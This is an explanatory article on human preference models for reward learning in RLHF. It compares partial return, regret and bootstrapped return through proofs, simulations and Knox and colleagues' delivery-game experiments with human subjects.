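# Partial return and regret as models of human preference in reward learning

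## What do the partial-return and regret models say about human preferences?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Reward is a number given for each step of behaviour, and the reward function is the rule that assigns it. This rule is easy to write for a game with a score, but much harder for a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg, two examples from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017) by Christiano, Leike and colleagues. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead infers the reward function from people's choices. A person watches two short stretches of behaviour (segments) and picks the better one. After many such choices, a learning algorithm finds the reward function that best accounts for them, and the agent trains on it as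 it would on a hand-written one.

The algorithm needs an assumption about how people choose, because a choice alone does not reveal the reasons for it. This assumption is called a preference model, and it is a formula for the probability that a person with a given reward function prefers one segment to another. Most RLHF research assumes that people tend to prefer the segment with the larger sum of rewards, called its partial return. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) rejected this assumption and proposed that people judge each segment by how far its decisions fall short of the best available ones. They call this shortfall regret, and it is measured as the amount of expected reward lost. It is distinct from the emotion of regret and from regret theory in economics, in which people choose so as to avoid feeling that emotion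 later.

### How choices become a reward function

The formal setting is a Markov decision process. At each step the agent is in some state $s$ (for a delivery van on a grid, the square it occupies), takes an action $a$ (a move to a neighbouring square), receives a reward $r$ and arrives in a next state $s'$. Transitions are deterministic if the state and action determine the next state, and stochastic if chance also affects it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in every state. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1, sets how much future rewards count, so a reward $t$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^t$. Knox and colleagues mostly set $\gamma = 1$, so that delay does not reduce a reward's weight, and assume that tasks finish in terminal states, after which there is no more reward.

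A segment $\sigma$ is a sequence of states and actions. The person comparing two segments sees the behaviour but not the rewards. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments with Atari games and simulated robots, segments were video clips of one to two seconds, and contractors typically took three to five seconds to compare a pair. They could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. Pairs they declined to compare were left out of the data.

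Each remaining answer becomes a pair of numbers $(\mu_1, \mu_2)$: (1, 0) if the person preferred the first segment, (0, 1) for the second, and (0.5, 0.5) for a tie. The algorithm then looks for the reward function $\hat r$ with the lowest cross-entropy loss over the whole data set:

$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \big[\mu_1 \log P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r) + \mu_2 \log P(\sigma_2 \succ \sigma_1 \mid \hat r)\big]$$

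Here $P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2 \mid \hat r)$ is the probability that a person with reward function $\hat r$ prefers the first segment. Minimising this loss is the same as maximising the likelihood of the choices. If a candidate reward function gives 98 per cent to the segment the person chose, that choice adds about 0.02 to the loss. A prediction of 50 per cent adds 0.69, and a prediction of 2 per cent adds nearly 4, so the loss penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Computing the loss requires a formula for $P$, and the partial-return and regret models use different ones.

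### Partial return

The partial return of a segment with $T$ steps is the plain sum of its rewards, $R(\sigma) = r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_{T-1}$. The partial-return model makes the probability of choosing a segment grow exponentially with this sum:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{R(\sigma_1)}}{e^{R(\sigma_1)} + e^{R(\sigma_2)}} = \text{logistic}\big(R(\sigma_1) - R(\sigma_2)\big)$$

Dividing the numerator and denominator by $e^{R(\sigma_1)}$ gives the second form, since $\text{logistic}(x) = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. The probability of preferring $\sigma_1$ is 50 per cent when the two sums are equal, 73 per cent when its sum is higher by 1, and 98 per cent when its sum is higher by 4. Statisticians call this the Bradley-Terry model. Christiano and colleagues compare it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger player wins.

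The logistic curve allows for some human inconsistency, mostly when the comparison is close. Multiplying every reward by the same positive number doesn't change the best policy, but it makes the predicted choices more decisive if the number is above 1 and less decisive if it is below 1. The scale of the learned rewards therefore also reflects how consistent the person is. Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10 per cent chance that the answer is random, because they thought people make mistakes at some constant rate however lopsided the comparison. This would lower a prediction of 98 per cent to about 93 per cent.

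Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, credit that 2017 paper with popularising partial return. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the Bradley-Terry model over returns as the prevalent approach. For language models, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) presents the same logistic curve as canonical, but with a single score for the whole response instead of a sum over steps. According to *SP3O* (2026), most existing work still uses partial return, but Lin and Brown (2026), in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences*, describe partial return and regret as the "two mainstream preference models".

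The partial-return model is appealing partly because the algorithm only has to add up the rewards in a segment. But the sum ignores where the segment began and where it leaves the agent. Suppose a person cares only about winning at chess, so all the reward comes with the final result. Every segment from the middle of a game then has a partial return of zero, and the model predicts that the person is equally likely to prefer a segment with a brilliant move or one with a blunder. Knox and colleagues say the same problem arises in go, soccer and any task in which the aim is to reach a goal quickly.

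### Regret

To bring in the start and the end of a segment one needs a measure of how promising a state is. The optimal value $V^*(s)$ is the total future reward to expect from state $s$ if every later decision is the best one. A companion quantity, $Q^*(s, a)$, is the total to expect if the agent first takes action $a$ and does its best from then on; it equals the average of $r + V^*(s')$ over the possible next states. The difference between them is the optimal advantage:

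$$A^*(s, a) = Q^*(s, a) - V^*(s)$$

It is zero for a best action and negative for any other, and its size is the expected reward that the action throws away.

With deterministic transitions, the regret of a single step is $V^*(s_t) - [r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})]$: what the agent could expect before the step, less what it collected and can still expect afterwards. Over a whole segment these terms add up neatly. The value of each intermediate state enters once with a minus sign, as the end of one step, and once with a plus sign, as the start of the next, so only the two outer values survive:

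$$\text{regret}_d(\sigma) = V^*(s_0) - \big[R(\sigma) + V^*(s_T)\big]$$

The subscript marks the deterministic case. In his talk *Models of human preference for learning in sequential tasks*, Knox reads the bracket as the best possible return from the start state given that this segment has happened, and $V^*(s_0)$ as the best possible return with nothing yet decided. Partial return is still in there, as one term of three. The preference model keeps the logistic curve and puts regret into it, in reverse order because less regret is better:

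$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

This takes computing time. $V^*$ depends on the reward function the algorithm is trying to find, so the algorithm must compute, or at least approximate, new optimal values for each candidate reward function.

The contrast shows up in a small grid where every step earns −1 and the task ends at a goal, so the aim is to get there quickly. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, compare two segments of two steps each, one with optimal moves and the other with moves in the wrong direction. If both begin five squares from the goal, $V^*$ is −5 at the start of each.

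| | Two steps towards the goal | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Optimal value of the end state | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |
| Chance of preference, partial-return model | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of preference, regret model | 98% | 2% |

Each wrong step adds 2 to a segment's regret, 1 for taking it and 1 for undoing it, regardless of the starting distance. The regret model's 98 per cent depends on the scale of the rewards and would fall to 88 per cent at −0.5 a step, while partial return's 50 per cent would stay the same. If real people reliably choose the segment that heads for the goal, an algorithm that assumes partial return can fit their choices only by learning a reward function other than the true one, which is −1 everywhere.

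The partial-return model predicts no preference in the grid example, but Knox and colleagues also describe a pair of clips that it ranks in the wrong order. In the first, a fast car heads towards a brick wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the second, a car already on course for a crash escapes with a scrape. Only the second clip contains a penalty, so the partial-return model favours the first. The regret model reverses this ranking. Suppose a crash has a reward of −100 and a scrape −5, and a crash is certain by the end of the first clip. The first car starts out safe ($V^* = 0$), receives no penalty during the clip and ends at $V^* = -100$, for a regret of 100. The second starts where a scrape is the best possible outcome ($V^* = -5$), receives the −5 and ends safe, for a regret of 0. With these invented numbers, the partial-return model puts the probability of preferring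 the first clip above 99 per cent, while the regret model puts it near zero.

The value of the start state matters more when segments start from states of different value, as the clips of Christiano and colleagues generally did, than it does in the car example, where the first car ends up so much worse off. A chess player who defends a lost position perfectly and loses has no regret in this sense, but one who turns a won position into a draw has some, even though a draw is the better result. Knox and colleagues found it plausible that people would ignore the start state's value and tried a variant of regret without that term, but it never beat regret in their reward-learning tests.

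If both segments start in the same state, that state's value cancels from the comparison. If both also run to a terminal state, the end values are zero, and under deterministic transitions only the difference in partial return remains, so the two models become the same formula. Comparing complete attempts at a deterministic task from a common start therefore can't distinguish the models, but comparing short clips from the middle can.

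### Decisions, outcomes and luck

When outcomes depend on chance, a good decision can have a bad result and vice versa, so the deterministic regret formula no longer measures the quality of decisions. For example, suppose a lottery ticket costs 2 and has a one in a hundred chance of paying 100. Buying it loses 1 on average, so the best decision is to keep the money, and $V^*$ before the decision is 0. A buyer who wins ends up with 98, so the deterministic formula gives them a regret of −98, which is much better than the regret of 0 it gives someone who correctly chose not to buy.

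Knox and colleagues repair the formula by adding a correction at every step, $[r_t + V^*(s_{t+1})] - Q^*(s_t, a_t)$. This is the gap between how the step turned out and how it could be expected to turn out, or in one word its luck. The terms for the actual result cancel and leave the general definition:

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

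The corrected regret no longer includes any reward that the agent actually received, and the next state matters only as the starting point for the next decision. In the lottery, the correction is +99 for the winner and −1 for the loser, so both have a regret of exactly 1, while the person who abstained has a regret of 0. The regret model therefore predicts a 73 per cent probability of preferring abstention to either ticket, and a 50 per cent probability of preferring the winning ticket to the losing one. With a discount factor below 1, each step's regret is weighted by $\gamma^t$ and the argument is otherwise the same.

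Even odds between winning and losing will strike many readers as odd, and there is a model for people who find it so. It uses the uncorrected quantity with its sign reversed:

$$\text{change in expected return}(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + V^*(s_T) - V^*(s_0)$$

Change in expected return takes account of where a segment starts and ends, as regret does, but it also includes the effect of luck, so it scores outcomes. A winning lottery ticket scores +98, a losing one −2, and not buying a ticket 0. Under deterministic transitions it equals negative regret, and the 2022 experiments with people used a deterministic task, so they could not distinguish the two. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) treats them as distinct models and illustrates the difference with a grid of tunnels, each of which drops a vehicle at the mouth of another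 tunnel chosen at random. One exit has a sheep on it, and hitting the sheep gives a reward of −50 and ends the trip. When two routes through this grid are compared, change in expected return favours the one that ends in the better place, while regret favours the one with the better decisions.

The choice between the two models matters even when human labels are simulated. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) generates its simulated labels from change in expected return because of the 2022 findings. The two kinds of judgement also give different information about what a person wants. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues illustrate this with the same lottery, where we can learn from judgements based on partial return that winning is better than losing, and from those based on regret that buying a ticket was a mistake.

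### What the regret model assumes

Knox and colleagues name three assumptions behind their regret model. One is logistic noise, which economists and psychologists also use to describe choice. The partial-return model shares this assumption, so it gives no reason to favour either model. Another is that people judge decisions and disregard luck. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold. They suspect that people can judge either the decisions or the outcomes, including luck, and that training or interface design can push them towards one or the other. The assumption makes no difference when transitions are deterministic, and when they are not, change in expected return can replace regret.

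The regret model's most important assumption is that people can recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. *SP3O* also calls this the model's main assumption, and states it as evaluators knowing the advantage function or being able to estimate it. People can do this without calculating $V^*$, as when a driver sees that a car is about to hit a wall. Knox and colleagues expect the assumption to hold less well where people have less expertise, and they note that many methods of learning from demonstrations similarly assume that demonstrators act optimally apart from some noise.

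However, the logistic curve only allows for errors that scatter around the true difference in regret. If a person misjudges the same kind of position in the same direction every time, the algorithm will treat the misjudgement as part of what that person wants. Marklund and Van Roy base their objection on this point. Their alternative, bootstrapped return, replaces $V^*$ with the person's own estimate, right or wrong, of the reward still to come.

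## Can a person's goals be recovered from preferences under each model?

Even if people choose exactly as one of the models predicts, an algorithm that assumes the same model and can ask unlimited questions could still fail to learn what they want, because people with different goals might give the same answers. Knox and colleagues call a preference model identifiable if its preferences always contain enough information to work out the best behaviour. In their definition, the model labels every possible pair of segments of some fixed length infinitely many times, and the algorithm then finds the reward function and discount factor with the lowest loss on those labels. The model is identifiable if the learned reward function and discount factor have the same optimal policies as those that generated the labels, for every task and segment length.

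They proved that regret is identifiable and that partial return, in three situations, is not.

### Why regret identifies the best behaviour

With unlimited labels, the best-fitting reward function reproduces the true probability of preference for every pair of segments, so it also ranks the segments in the true order. The top-ranked segments are those with zero regret, in which every action is optimal. Every optimal action appears in at least one of them, since a segment can begin with that action and continue optimally. The top-ranked segments therefore show which actions are optimal in each state, and a policy is optimal exactly when it takes only those actions. So two reward functions that produce the same order must have the same optimal policies.

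This argument uses only the order of segments by regret. It holds whether a person picks the segment with less regret every time or only 51 per cent of the time, as long as they pick each segment half the time when the two have equal regret.

The theorem guarantees recovery of the set of optimal policies in the environment where the person made the choices, but not of the reward function. In the earlier grid, each step has a reward of −1. A reward function that gives 0 for each step towards the goal and −2 for each step away would produce the same regret for every segment. No number of preferences would therefore be enough to distinguish the two, even though the first describes a wish to arrive quickly and the second is closer to directions for one particular map.

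### Where partial return falls short

In the simplest case where partial return fails, an agent chooses between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble that pays 11 or −10 at even odds. The gamble is better because it is worth 0.5 on average. If the prize drops from 11 to 9, the average falls to −0.5 and the safe option is better. But a person who always prefers the higher partial return ranks winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing in both cases, so the labels are identical. Under regret, both outcomes of the gamble rank above the safe option when the prize is 11 and below it when the prize is 9, so the labels differ. Change in expected return has the same weakness as partial return here, because it also scores outcomes.

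The problem can arise without chance. Suppose the agent can finish a task with one step that has a reward of −10 or with two steps that have a reward of −4 each. The longer route is better, but it would be worse if its steps had a reward of −6 each. Someone who compares single steps prefers a step from the longer route in both cases and never compares the whole routes.

Both examples assume that choices contain no noise. If choices follow the logistic curve, their frequencies reveal the missing information. The person would pick the safe option over a win of 11 about once in 60,000 comparisons, and over a win of 9 about once in 8,000. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited logistic choices based on partial return determine the reward of every transition that can occur. Noiseless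 choices may reveal only the order of the rewards and whether each is positive, negative or zero. Skalse and colleagues caution that the result for logistic choices depends heavily on the exact form of the noise. Knox and colleagues call this reliance on noise "an undesirable crutch", since the noise is supposed to represent human error.

In the gamble, regret depends only on the average reward, so a reward function that assigns 0.5 to either outcome produces the same regrets as the true one. This is harmless at even odds, but if the chance of winning fell to 40 per cent, the real gamble would lose 1.6 on average and an agent maximising the learned reward would still take it. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that any data computable from a Q-function, including preferences based on regret, put essentially no constraint on the expected reward in a new environment with different transition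 probabilities. Logistic choices based on partial return do better, at least with unlimited data, because they reveal the rewards for winning and losing separately.

Partial return has another failure, which occurs with or without noise. Knox and colleagues compare segments of equal length, so adding the same number to every reward raises both sums equally and leaves every preference probability unchanged. The addition doesn't affect the best policy if all attempts at a task last equally long, but it can reverse the goal if the agent's behaviour determines when the task ends. In the grid with −1 per step, adding 2 makes each step worth +1, so the best policy is to stay away from the goal forever. Preferences based on regret would distinguish the original reward from the changed one, because the change makes different actions optimal and so reorders the segments.

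This is consistent with the positive result of Skalse and colleagues, because they allow comparisons between segments of different lengths and define the reward after a task ends as zero. Knox and colleagues similarly propose setting the reward after termination to zero and including segments that end early. A three-step segment that reaches the goal after one step then has a partial return of −1, against −3 for a segment that keeps driving, and the model gives it an 88 per cent chance of being preferred. With a reward of +1 per step, the partial returns would be 1 and 3 and the chance would fall to 12 per cent, so the labels distinguish the two reward functions.

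The repair adds an assumption that doesn't come from the preferences, that people place no value on the time after an attempt ends. Knox and colleagues doubt that this always holds, since finishing may free the agent for other useful work. Other researchers have normalised the learned rewards or forced every attempt to last equally long, and Knox and colleagues criticise them for not explaining what this implies about the person's goals.

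Partial return also fails with one-step segments if the algorithm doesn't know the discount factor. Suppose an agent can get a reward of 1 now or 3 two steps later. It should wait if the discount factor is 0.9, which makes the later reward worth 2.43, but not if it is 0.5, which makes the later reward worth 0.75. Comparisons of single steps show only that 3 is more than 1, because discounting starts at a segment's second step. Noise in the preferences doesn't reveal the discount factor either. Regret avoids the problem because even a single step's regret includes the discounted value of what follows. Skalse and colleagues treat the discount factor as known, so this problem doesn't arise in their analysis.

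### Tests with simulated preferences

Knox and colleagues also measured how each model performs with a limited number of preferences, from 3 to 3,000. They generated 100 random grid worlds with deterministic moves, used each model to label random three-step segments, and then used the same model to learn a reward function from those labels. They counted a policy as near-optimal if it scored above 0.9 on a scale where random behaviour gets 0 and the best policy gets 1.

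Regret did slightly better than partial return at every data size, with and without noise. In one count, regret reached near-optimal behaviour in 51 grids with three preferences, compared with 41 for partial return. With 3,000 preferences, the counts were 96 and 91. These figures include the repair for early endings, without which partial return did worse and regret did about the same. Longer segments also helped partial return, which roughly matched regret when preferences were noiseless and compared 20-step segments, presumably because a long segment shows more of an action's consequences.

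The differences were starker in small grids with one safe cell worth 50 and risky cells that gave a high or a low reward with equal probability. Knox and colleagues tested four pairs of high and low rewards, each on ten grids with 3,000 comparisons per grid. Regret succeeded in every grid, but partial return failed in all ten where the risky cells gave 1,000 or −50, even with logistic noise, which in theory supplies the missing information. This is probably because noise would almost never make a simulated person prefer 50 to 1,000, so 3,000 comparisons contain no such choice. Yet with rewards of 100 and −1,000, where the gaps are also large, noise raised partial return's success from none of the ten grids to all of them.

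### When the person is wrong about the world

In the proof and in these tests, the person and the algorithm use the same optimal values, which means they agree about how the environment works. Marklund and Van Roy think this is often unrealistic, because one reason to build AI systems is to make decisions that people can't make well.

Their example is a robot that should reach a treasure quickly, on a grid that a person may wrongly believe wraps around, so that a robot leaving on the left reappears on the right. To put invented numbers on it, take a row of six squares with a treasure worth 10 at the right end and a cost of 1 per step. The robot starts on the second square from the left. One segment takes it a single step left, to the edge, and the other takes it two steps right. (Marklund and Van Roy allow segments of different lengths.) With $V$ for the person's own estimate of future reward,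 the formula for bootstrapped return is:

$$\text{bootstrapped return}(\sigma) = R(\sigma) + V(s_T)$$

| | One step left | Two steps right | Chance of preferring left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | −1 | −2 | 73% |
| Bootstrapped return, person who knows there is a wall | −1 + 5 = 4 | −2 + 8 = 6 | 12% |
| Bootstrapped return, person who believes the row wraps around | −1 + 9 = 8 | −2 + 8 = 6 | 88% |

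Both people want the same thing but give opposite answers. An algorithm that uses the regret model and accounts for the wall predicts 12 per cent. To fit the mistaken person's answers, the algorithm has to assign a large reward to the left edge, and a robot trained on that reward function would head for the wall.

An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return learns two functions from the choices, $r$ for the goal and $V$ for the person's forecast, so a mistake in the forecast can go into $V$ instead of $r$. The algorithm can separate the two because $V$ depends only on where a segment ends. When two segments end in the same state, the forecast cancels and the choice depends only on reward. After learning the rewards from such pairs, the algorithm can learn the forecast from pairs with different endings. In chess, a person may prefer segments in which they capture the queen, and the algorithm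 can attribute this to $V$ while $r$ still rewards only winning.

Marklund and Van Roy give this idea a formal basis in two axioms. They distinguish the person's preferences between segments, which an algorithm can ask about, from preferences between lotteries over endless futures, which represent the person's actual goals. Their axioms are:

- **Reward representation.** Some reward function expresses the preferences between lotteries, in the sense that the person prefers the lottery with more expected reward in the long run.
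- **Alignment.** The person imagines some way in which the future unfolds, consisting of a policy and transition probabilities, and prefers one segment to another exactly when they would prefer the lottery that starts with that segment and continues in the imagined way.

The Alignment Theorem states that, under these axioms, some pair $(r, V)$ reproduces all the person's preferences between segments, and that in any such pair, $r$ also expresses the preferences between lotteries. This holds even if the future the person imagines is completely wrong. The result is stronger than the one for regret because it recovers the reward function itself, up to multiplication by a positive number and the addition of a constant, and so isn't tied to the environment of the original choices. The constant doesn't change how futures are ranked, because every future is endless.

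### How far the Alignment Theorem reaches

The theorem covers finite sets of states and actions, and it assumes that rewards depend on a state the algorithm can observe, which Marklund and Van Roy call a strong assumption. It also requires that, in the future the person imagines, the starting point doesn't affect how often each state occurs in the long run. A person who thinks a crash would leave the car wrecked forever, while a safe arrival would leave it parked forever, violates this condition unless both endings are modeled as leading to a common final state. Similarly, to handle people who judge by partial return and ignore the future, Marklund and Van Roy add a fictitious state in which nothing more happens and treat it as the imagined continuation of every segment.

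The theorem also requires that the algorithm can ask for preferences between segments of every length. Long segments take the place of lotteries, because a long sequence that mixes good and bad steps in some proportion works like a gamble with those odds. With short segments, Marklund and Van Roy rely on logistic noise to identify the reward function. Knox and colleagues object to the same reliance in partial return.

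The method also needs a lot of data. In a simulation on a 25-square grid, Marklund and Van Roy gave two artificial people the same goal, but one of them believed the grid wrapped around. The algorithm recovered the shared reward function from either person's choices between three-step segments, but it needed about 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward range. Larger forecasts slowed the learning, and showing pairs that ended in the same state sped it up. Knox and colleagues used at most 3,000 preferences, but their reward functions had fewer unknowns, and they measured the quality of the policy rather than the error in the rewards.

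Marklund and Van Roy also examine what happens if the algorithm assumes one model and people follow another. Their results below are for unlimited data and an algorithm that has the true transition probabilities.

| People choose by | Algorithm assumes partial return | Algorithm assumes regret | Algorithm assumes bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Aligned | Not in general | Aligned |
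| Regret, correct beliefs | Aligned | Aligned | Aligned |
| Regret, wrong beliefs | Not in general | Not in general | Not in general |
| Bootstrapped return | Not in general | Not in general | Aligned |

An algorithm that assumes bootstrapped return can handle choices based on partial return, because partial return is the case where $V$ is zero everywhere. Regret doesn't include partial return as a special case. Suppose that in a good state, staying gives slightly less reward than moving, but moving leads to a bad state where every step gives a large negative reward. A person who compares single steps by partial return prefers the move, and an algorithm that assumes regret infers that moving is the best decision. An algorithm that assumes partial return can also go wrong with choices based on bootstrapped return, even if the person's forecasts are correct. If a worse action mostly appears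 in segments that end in high-value states, the algorithm gives that action the higher reward.

The row for regret with wrong beliefs shows that bootstrapped return does not always separate goals from beliefs. If the person who believes in the wrap-around judges each move against the best move on the imagined map, the mistake affects how they rate the actions themselves, and all three algorithms learn to reward moving left at the edge. Bootstrapped return can account for a false belief about what follows a segment, but not for a false standard for judging the decisions within it. Marklund and Van Roy suggest a partial extension, a learned term for the start state, which would let their model also cover the deterministic form of regret.

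Later work has drawn on both partial return and regret. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) uses bootstrapped return but goes back to the optimal value function instead of the person's own estimate. *SP3O* places its model between partial return and regret. Its score uses a version of the Q-function, and it may require the evaluator to know much less than regret does.

The researchers who developed the regret model have replied only in passing. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues describe change in expected return as closely related to bootstrapped return, acknowledge that their version assumes optimal values and a person who knows how the environment works, and leave the alternative to future work. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues, including Knox, 2025) adds beliefs to the regret model, but these are beliefs about how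 capable the agent is, and the model still uses the true environment.

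## Which model do people's preferences follow?

The proofs and simulations assume that choices follow a known formula. To test which formula better describes real people's choices, researchers need to know what those people want, which they can't observe directly. Knox and colleagues therefore gave subjects a goal. They taught them a delivery game with rewards in dollars, asked them to compare clips from it, and checked which model better predicted their answers.

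### The delivery experiment

In the game, a yellow van moves around a grid of 10 by 10 squares. The van earns 50 for reaching the destination and loses 50 for hitting a sheep, and either ends the trip. It loses 1 for each move on plain road and 2 for each move on brick. Some squares also hold a coin, which adds 1, or a roadblock, which subtracts 1. Coins stay in place after the van collects them, but they at best cancel the loss from a move, so the best plan from every square is to drive to the destination. Knox and colleagues wanted bad driving to be easy to spot but the best route hard to work out. That difficulty makes the test harder for the regret model, which is based on the assumption that people recognise optimal behaviour.

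Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person drove the van on practice maps and on the map used in the experiment, then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments. They could answer left, right, "same" or "can't tell", and the researchers left the "can't tell" answers out of the analysis. The researchers also discarded the data of 58 people who scored below 4.5 out of 7 on a quiz about the rules, and of 35 more who at least once preferred hitting a sheep to not hitting one. That left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

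The researchers deliberately chose many pairs in which partial return and regret favour different segments, so the sample from nearly 30 million possible pairs was not random.

The partial-return model can be checked without using either formula, because it makes the same prediction for all pairs of segments whose partial returns differ by the same amount. Within groups of such pairs, people tended to choose the segment that improved the van's position more (the rank correlation was at least 0.3), so something besides the rewards in the segments affected their choices.

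Knox and colleagues compared the models by giving each one the true rewards, fitting a scale on nine tenths of the data and measuring the loss on the remaining tenth, repeating this for every tenth. They also fitted a mixture that weights the three parts of deterministic regret separately: the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. The table's last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the actual answers.

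| Model | Loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Partial return | 0.620 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56% |
| Fitted mixture | 0.548 | 58% |

Regret predicts better than partial return, but neither predicts individual choices well. Part of the remaining loss is unavoidable, because each answer of "same" gives a loss of at least 0.693 under any of these models. Allowing for a constant rate of random answers, as Christiano and colleagues did, didn't improve any of the predictions.

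The mixture differs from regret mainly in how much weight it gives the start value. With the largest weight scaled to 1, its weights were −0.53 for the start value, 1.0 for partial return and 0.94 for the end value. Regret requires −1, 1 and 1, and partial return requires 0, 1 and 0. People therefore gave the end value nearly the full weight that regret requires, but gave the start value only about half. Suppose two vans each take three optimal steps at the same cost, one from a square with an optimal value of 40 and the other from a square with 30. Both segments have zero regret, so the regret model predicts that people are equally likely to prefer either one. The mixture predicts an 80 per cent chance that they prefer the van that started at 40.

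### Learning the rewards from people's choices

Knox and colleagues next split the data into between 1 and 100 equal parts and learned a reward function from each part. To save computing time, the regret algorithm estimated optimal values from a set of 70 policies, none of them optimal for the true rewards. With roughly 18 to 90 preferences, regret led to near-optimal driving more often than partial return. With about 180 or more, both models always led to near-optimal driving, although regret's average score was still slightly higher. The reward function had only six unknown numbers, which helps explain why so few preferences were enough.

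The mixture described people's choices best, but it was no better for learning from them. Regret matched or beat it at every data size.

Partial return did this well only because Knox and colleagues had collected extra data for it. In their first round of 1,437 preferences, both segments in a pair always had the same number of steps before any ending, so under partial return it was impossible to tell from the data whether a step costs money or earns it. On the scale from 0 for random driving to 1 for the best, partial return scored −12.7 and regret 0.999. The researchers then ran a second round solely to improve partial return's performance, including pairs in which one trip ends earlier than the other. When they later removed just those early endings from the full data set, partial return's score fell back to −12.7. This failure comes from the identifiability problem and isn't evidence about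 how people choose.

Regret's advantage was also less clear on maps other than the original. On 100 new maps with the same rewards, the partial return model failed to produce near-optimal driving about twice as often as the regret model at two of the data sizes, but the models did about equally well at four others. None of the differences was statistically significant (p > 0.2), and Knox and colleagues say they can't conclude that regret is superior on these maps.

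Assuming the regret model may also be riskier if people's preferences don't follow it. In simulations where one model generated the preferences and the other was used to learn from them, the partial return model performed better on regret-based preferences than the regret model did on preferences based on partial return.

### How much the delivery data can settle

Choosing pairs on which the models disagree is an efficient way to tell them apart, but the gap between 0.620 and 0.573 therefore doesn't estimate the gap on ordinary clips. Removing 93 of the 143 subjects for not avoiding the sheep gives neither model an obvious advantage, because both predict that people will avoid it. However, the remaining subjects are more attentive and consistent than an unfiltered group of annotators would be.

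A more serious limit is that the experiment gave subjects a goal and the complete rules of a small world. It therefore tests how people apply a reward function they have just learned when their beliefs about the environment are mostly right. It can't show what happens when those beliefs are wrong, which is the case that worries Marklund and Van Roy.

The people who proposed the regret model also designed the experiment and collected the data. Two later studies with human subjects add to the evidence, but Knox co-wrote both, so neither is an independent test.

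### Can researchers change which model people follow?

In a paper last revised in April 2026, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues asked which model people's preferences already follow and whether those preferences could be made to follow a given model more closely. Their experiments included control groups whose choices they did not try to influence.

They tried three methods:

- **Showing the numbers.** The screen displayed each segment's partial return or its regret, which they called "opportunity cost". This is only a proof of concept, since it requires knowing the reward function in advance.
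- **Training.** People learned to calculate one of the two quantities and compared six practice pairs without guidance. The researchers then told them to choose by that quantity and gave them feedback on 12 more practice pairs.
- **Rewording the question.** Instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people saw "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

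The table gives the percentage of choices that each model predicted correctly when it always predicted the segment with the higher partial return or the lower regret. Each cell gives the result for the control group first, then for the group that the researchers tried to influence towards that model.

| Method | People per group | Partial return | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 39 (partial return), 43 (regret), 42 (control) | 48.6% → 75.3% | 55.9% → 75.8% |
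| Training, same game | 10 | 53.7% → 75.5% | 68.8% → 75.4% |
| Training, then a new game | 10 | 60.0% → 86.3% | 72.9% → 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 9 | 54.8% → 65.2% | 69.9% → 68.7% |

All four shifts towards partial return were statistically significant. For regret, the only significant effects came from showing the numbers and from training in the same game.

The control groups are the table's best evidence of what people do by default, and regret predicted the preferences of all four better than partial return did. But the control group for showing the numbers probably isn't new evidence. Its 42 people, plus the 8 who labelled the extra pairs with early endings, add up to the 50 in the 2022 experiment, and the procedure was the same. If these are the same data, the 2022 subjects were asked "Which shows better behavior?", which arguably invites them to judge decisions.

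The other three control groups answered the more neutral "Which path do you prefer?", and most of their segments were random moves, so the researchers had not picked them to make the models disagree. Regret's lead was nevertheless larger, at 13 to 15 percentage points. This partly answers the objections about pair selection and wording, although the result comes from 29 people. These choices were also easier for regret to predict because both segments in a pair began in the same state, so the start value, which people had underweighted in 2022, cancelled out. For the same reason, they can't distinguish regret from bootstrapped return with a correct forecast.

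Training people to use partial return worked, but they agreed with the rule less often than people trained in regret agreed with theirs. The average ratings were 4.2 for partial return and 6.3 for regret, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). Preferences that fit the model better did not always lead to better learning. After training in the same game, reward functions learned with regret improved, but those learned with partial return did worse than those from the control group. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute the worse result to partial return's identifiability problems.

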